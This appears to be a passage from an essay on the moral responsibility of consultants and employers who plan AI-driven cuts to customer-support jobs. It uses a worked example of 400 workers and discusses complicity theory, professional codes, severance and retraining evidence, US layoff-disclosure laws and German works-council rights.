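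Oddly, the second half of the formula doesn't depend on how bad the wrong is. Someone who fully shares the purpose of a petty wrong gets as much blame from that half as someone who does so for a terrible one.

The summary counts consultants who customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people as co-principals, because they carry out part of the wrong themselves. By the same reasoning, a consultant who gives support staff a false reason for an interview has deceived them personally, even if the managers wrote the script. Consultancies will be in this position more often as they move from advice to installation.

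The defence also works only if the managers saw the alternatives. A consultant who estimates the costs and savings only for cutting 400 posts can't say that the managers freely rejected the more profitable plan from the fee example, which cut 100 posts and moved 300 people to new work.

### "We only carry out decisions"

Lovely heard this defence at McKinsey, phrased as "execution, not policy". In the This is Hell! interview *A McKinsey Whistleblower Spills the Beans*, he calls the defence a "moral abdication of responsibility" and says the line between carrying out a policy and taking part in it is "just a fiction".

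That is too strong for someone with no discretion, such as the payroll clerk who processes the final wages, but it is fair to the consultant, who has a lot. After a board approves cutting 400 posts by next December, someone still has to work out which teams go first, whether the company fills its vacancies from among the 400 workers, and how accurate the system must be before anyone leaves.

So many people fill in these details that it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. Thompson preferred to ask what each official did and knew, and whether the official's excuses were good, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Blaming only the person at the top lets everyone else off, and that person may not have known what was happening.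 Blaming the whole organisation treats those who objected the same as those who devised the plan.

At the support centre, a partner agreed the scope, an analyst counted the hours, an engineer recorded how staff handle calls, a personnel manager wrote the misleading invitation and the chief executive approved the budget. The analyst can reasonably say that counting hours deceived nobody, but the partner and the personnel manager can't say the same of their work, and neither can an engineer who knew the real purpose and repeated the false one. To apply Thompson's approach, an investigator needs records of who knew what, and consultancies and their clients normally keep those records confidential.

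### "Someone else would do the work"

This is often true. The company could hire another consultancy within weeks, just as McKinsey could have replaced Lovely on the ICE project.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part changed the result. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew noticeably affected the destruction. If people were answerable only for the difference they made individually, almost none of the airmen would have been answerable for the burned city.

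His principle covers harm as well as wrongdoing, so it reaches further than Lepora and Goodin's account. Even if the company is honest and generous, a consultant who helped plan the loss of 400 jobs would be answerable for it, though not necessarily guilty. The consultant could respond by explaining the plan to the staff in person or helping them find work.

A critic can object that Kutz makes consultants answerable without making the 400 staff better off. If the consultant resigns and a less scrupulous one takes over, the staff may get worse terms. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but they hold that the contribution is still wrong in itself. A consultant who stays to improve the plan should therefore be able to name the improvement, such as an honest explanation to staff before the interviews begin, and should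 leave if the managers refuse it. Otherwise, a consultant could use the hope of improving a plan to justify staying on any project indefinitely.

The consultant should also check whether the excuse is accurate. The client would certainly find a replacement, but perhaps not immediately. If the search delayed the cuts by three months, the 400 workers would earn another $6 million in total. A refusal may also make the managers wonder whether the next firm will object to the same condition.

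### "Our duty is to the client"

Clients need advisers who keep their secrets and work hard for them. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum asks how much professional duties like these can justify. One of his cases is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the French king and then the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could say that he was simply doing his job well. Applbaum argues that a professional role can't by itself make it permissible to treat people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Professional language doesn't change this either. The false explanation given to the support staff is still a lie, even if the consultant calls it "communications planning".

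Lawyers have a better case than consultants for putting clients first, because in court the other side usually has a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. The 400 support workers have no consultant of their own, and no neutral person compares the arguments before the managers decide.

Professional codes reflect the difference between consultants and some of the technical staff they work with.

| Code | Whose interests come first | What it requires towards others | Whom it binds |
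|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Management Consultants USA | The client's | Members report illegal or dangerous conduct they find within the scope of their work | Members, who join voluntarily |
| National Society of Professional Engineers (US) | The public's safety, health and welfare | Engineers speak up when someone overrules them in a way that endangers life or property | Members; state boards separately discipline licensed engineers |
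| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | The public good | Members avoid harm and consider everyone their work affects | Members, who join voluntarily |

To protect clients, the consultants' code tells members to disclose any financial interest in products they recommend, which would cover a stake in an AI supplier. But management consultants in the United States don't need a licence, so they can avoid the code by not joining the institute. A strategist may therefore have made commitments only to the client and the firm, even when working with an engineer who, as an ACM member, has promised to put the public good first.

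A duty to the public wouldn't necessarily save the 400 jobs, because the public also includes six million customers, and none of these codes gives a way to weigh their $4 against a support worker's $30,000. The duty would be more useful against the managers' condition, since it is hard to see how deceiving 400 people serves the public good. It would also give an engineer who objected grounds beyond personal conscience.

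### What the company and the consultant could do

Employers can respond to displacement in several ways, each with a somewhat different justification. The costs below assume that the 400 workers have been at the company for an average of six years.

| What the company could provide | Why the workers might deserve it | Cost for 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reasons | They can't plan or object sensibly if the company misleads them | Almost nothing |
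| An extra month's notice | Most of the loss comes from gaps between jobs | $2 million |
| Consultation before the decision | They know the work, and the plan affects them most | Some weeks of delay |
| Retraining, at $8,000 each | The company is making their skills less valuable | $3.2 million |
| Severance of a week's pay per year of service | They relied on the job and lose it through no fault of their own | $2.8 million |
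| A tenth of the first year's savings | Their knowledge helped to build the system | $2.4 million |

The priced items total $10.4 million, or about five months of wage savings. The severance would cost much less than the $4.8 million that the consultant in the fee example earns for cutting 400 posts. A profitable company can afford all of these items, so it can't claim it had no choice if it provides none of them. A struggling company might have to choose among them, but telling the truth costs almost nothing, so it should still do that.

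The case for sharing the gains is the most disputed. Owners can reply that they paid for the system, risked its failure, and had already paid the staff for their knowledge. But the company paid the staff to answer calls. If it wants to use their knowledge for another purpose, it could ask them and offer a price, as it would with any supplier. The 600 who stay also helped build the system and might fairly ask for a share.

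The consultant controls less money than the employer. If the consultancy gave 5% of its $4.8 million fee to the 400 workers, each would receive $600. But it can include the table's costs in the business case from the start, estimate the cost of the plan that moves 300 people to other work, and refuse to mislead the people it interviews. It can also turn down a contract that pays it only for cutting jobs. None of this breaks its duty to the client, who would get a more complete analysis.

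### Whether retraining works

Consultancies recommend retraining more readily than severance, so it matters whether retraining helps. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues used records of 1.9 million spells of training in American government programmes between 2012 and 2024. They compared the people who trained with similar people who had asked for help but received only job search assistance. Customer service representatives were among the most common trainees from jobs that AI could largely do, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the results bear directly on the 400.

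Training raised earnings for people from such jobs by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter from 2022 to 2024. At the later rate, an $8,000 course would pay for itself in eight months. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to people moving into work less exposed to AI, and partly to courses in skills that complement it.

People from AI-exposed jobs who trained for other AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). This doesn't fit the usual advice to teach staff to use AI. A support worker may do better by training as a dental assistant than by learning to supervise the system that took over the calls, but the consultancy would then have less to sell and the company would lose an employee.

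The gains from training may not last through a wave of AI job cuts. In the earlier version, they came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers and more willing to hire people who had just changed trade. People who enrol in training may also be more determined than those who don't, and the researchers can match people on age or past earnings but not on determination.

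Randomised trials avoid that problem, and their results are mixed. Fortson and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, found that one-to-one help from employment staff in the American public system raised earnings, but that adding money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed trials of more selective programmes, which screen applicants and train them for jobs in a particular industry where employers are hiring. Those programmes produced large and lasting gains for low-wage workers. An employer that takes retraining seriously would therefore identify actual vacancies, inside or outside the company, before choosing courses.

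Some displaced workers will need much more help than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* identifies 34.7 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 23.9 million work in occupations that score above the median on an index of how well placed workers are to change jobs. Average results for trainees may not reflect how the other 10.8 million would fare. Retraining is therefore a poor substitute for severance, which helps even those who never find comparable work.

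### American rules on notice and disclosure

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff. New York requires 90 days' notice, and New Jersey requires severance pay, according to Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. These laws apply whatever the reason for the cuts, but several states have begun to ask employers whether AI was the reason.

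New York added a question to its layoff form in March 2025. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts, and name the technology. In a little more than a year, over 160 companies filed notices and none attributed the cuts to AI or automation (National Law Review, 2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026).

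AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers elsewhere readily mention it. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). Employers seem to give whichever reason suits the audience. Investors may like to hear about AI, while a state form creates a public record that a union or a lawyer could use. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" unless there is clear guidance on what counts.

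Connecticut's new law took effect in October 2026 and requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a more detailed law, Senate Bill 951, on 30 September, but it doesn't take effect until July 2027. It applies when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the cuts, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The word "substantially" matters because an earlier version covered only cuts that automation caused "in whole", so an employer could have avoided it by citing any second reason, such as a dip in sales.

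The August version of the bill, described by Reuters (2026), would have required employers to list the job functions they were automating, say whether retraining was available, and name whoever developed, sold or leased the technology. At the support centre, the employer would have had to name the AI supplier and perhaps an integrator that sold the system, but not a consultant who only planned the cuts.

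Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. A draft described by Ogletree Deakins would have applied starting at 25 workers, and the version the Assembly committee considered in July would have given displaced staff at larger employers the right to bid first for other jobs there. The signed law adds disclosures but keeps the existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California's notice rule covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days, so a company that cut 45 support jobs a month could cut 400 in nine months without triggering it, although federal law can combine cuts made over 90 days. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

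New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could show jobs that a company leaves vacant, which layoff notices miss. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when supporters were pressing her to do so.

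Congress has considered several ideas but passed none of those below.

| Federal proposal | What it would mean for the 400 support workers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | A publicly traded employer would report AI-related cuts to the Labor Department, which would publish the data | In the Senate since November 2025 and the House since June 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Their layoff notice would estimate the share of cuts due to AI and describe any retraining | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
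| AI Workforce Training Act | Their employer could claim 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 a person each year | Before the House |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5% | Before the Senate since October 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | A tax on AI companies would pay for training and a stronger safety net | Senate bill, September 2026 |

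Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the reporting and training bills, and Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) describes the discussion draft. The two most recent proposals appear in Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) and Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, with Democrats in control of both houses.

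The reporting proposals depend on employers being able to identify which cuts AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do this reliably. If calls to the support centre had already fallen by 15%, the company might attribute 150 of the 400 cuts to lower demand and the rest to AI, or all 400 to AI because the system could also have handled the old volume. The discussion draft would protect employers who estimate in good faith, which is sensible but also makes it hard to challenge an estimate that suits the employer.

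The other bills would provide money or training, but with limits. The training credit rewards courses on using, managing and developing AI, although Hyman and colleagues found that displaced people gain most by moving to work less exposed to AI. The longer benefits would begin only at an unemployment rate more than twice the current 4.1%, so they wouldn't help 400 people who lost their jobs in a strong economy. Kelly's tax comes closest to sharing the gains, but it would fall on AI companies, so the employer that saved $24 million and the consultant who planned the cuts could pay nothing.

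### The German works council's expert

Under American disclosure rules, workers mostly learn about a decision after the company has made it. German law lets them examine the plan earlier through a works council, which employees elect to represent them. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the employer must give the council all the documents it needs on the introduction and use of AI tools throughout a project, and a court can enforce this duty. The managers' condition at the support centre would be very hard to reconcile with it.

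A works council can make little use of documents it can't interpret. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains that since 2021, when Germany's Works Constitution Act first mentioned AI, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before that, an employer could argue that the council didn't need one. The employer pays for the expert, according to the CHRO Association's *German AI Works Toolkit*, but the two sides still have to agree on the terms.

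The expert partly serves as the adviser that workers otherwise lack. At the support centre, an expert could test whether the system does the work of 400 people, estimate how much time the remaining staff will spend correcting it, and ask why nobody priced the plan to move 300 people to other work. At $2,000 a day, a month of this work would cost about $40,000, compared with yearly savings of $24 million.

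In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer and works council also negotiate a social plan and whether and how a major change in operations should happen, according to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. A social plan sets out how the employer will soften workers' losses, usually with severance and sometimes with retraining. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, an arbitration board can impose one. The council can't veto the job cuts, so its power is mainly to delay them and make them more expensive.

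These rights have gaps. Many small companies have no works council, because their employees never elected one. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a council's claim that an employer needed its agreement before encouraging staff to use ChatGPT. The court ruled this way partly because staff used private accounts and the company hadn't installed the program on its own devices. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a support system connected to the company's customer database. The council's expert can also have a conflict of interest, since one who charges by the day earns more from a long dispute. The council should agree a scope and a price in advance, as a sensible company would with its own consultants.
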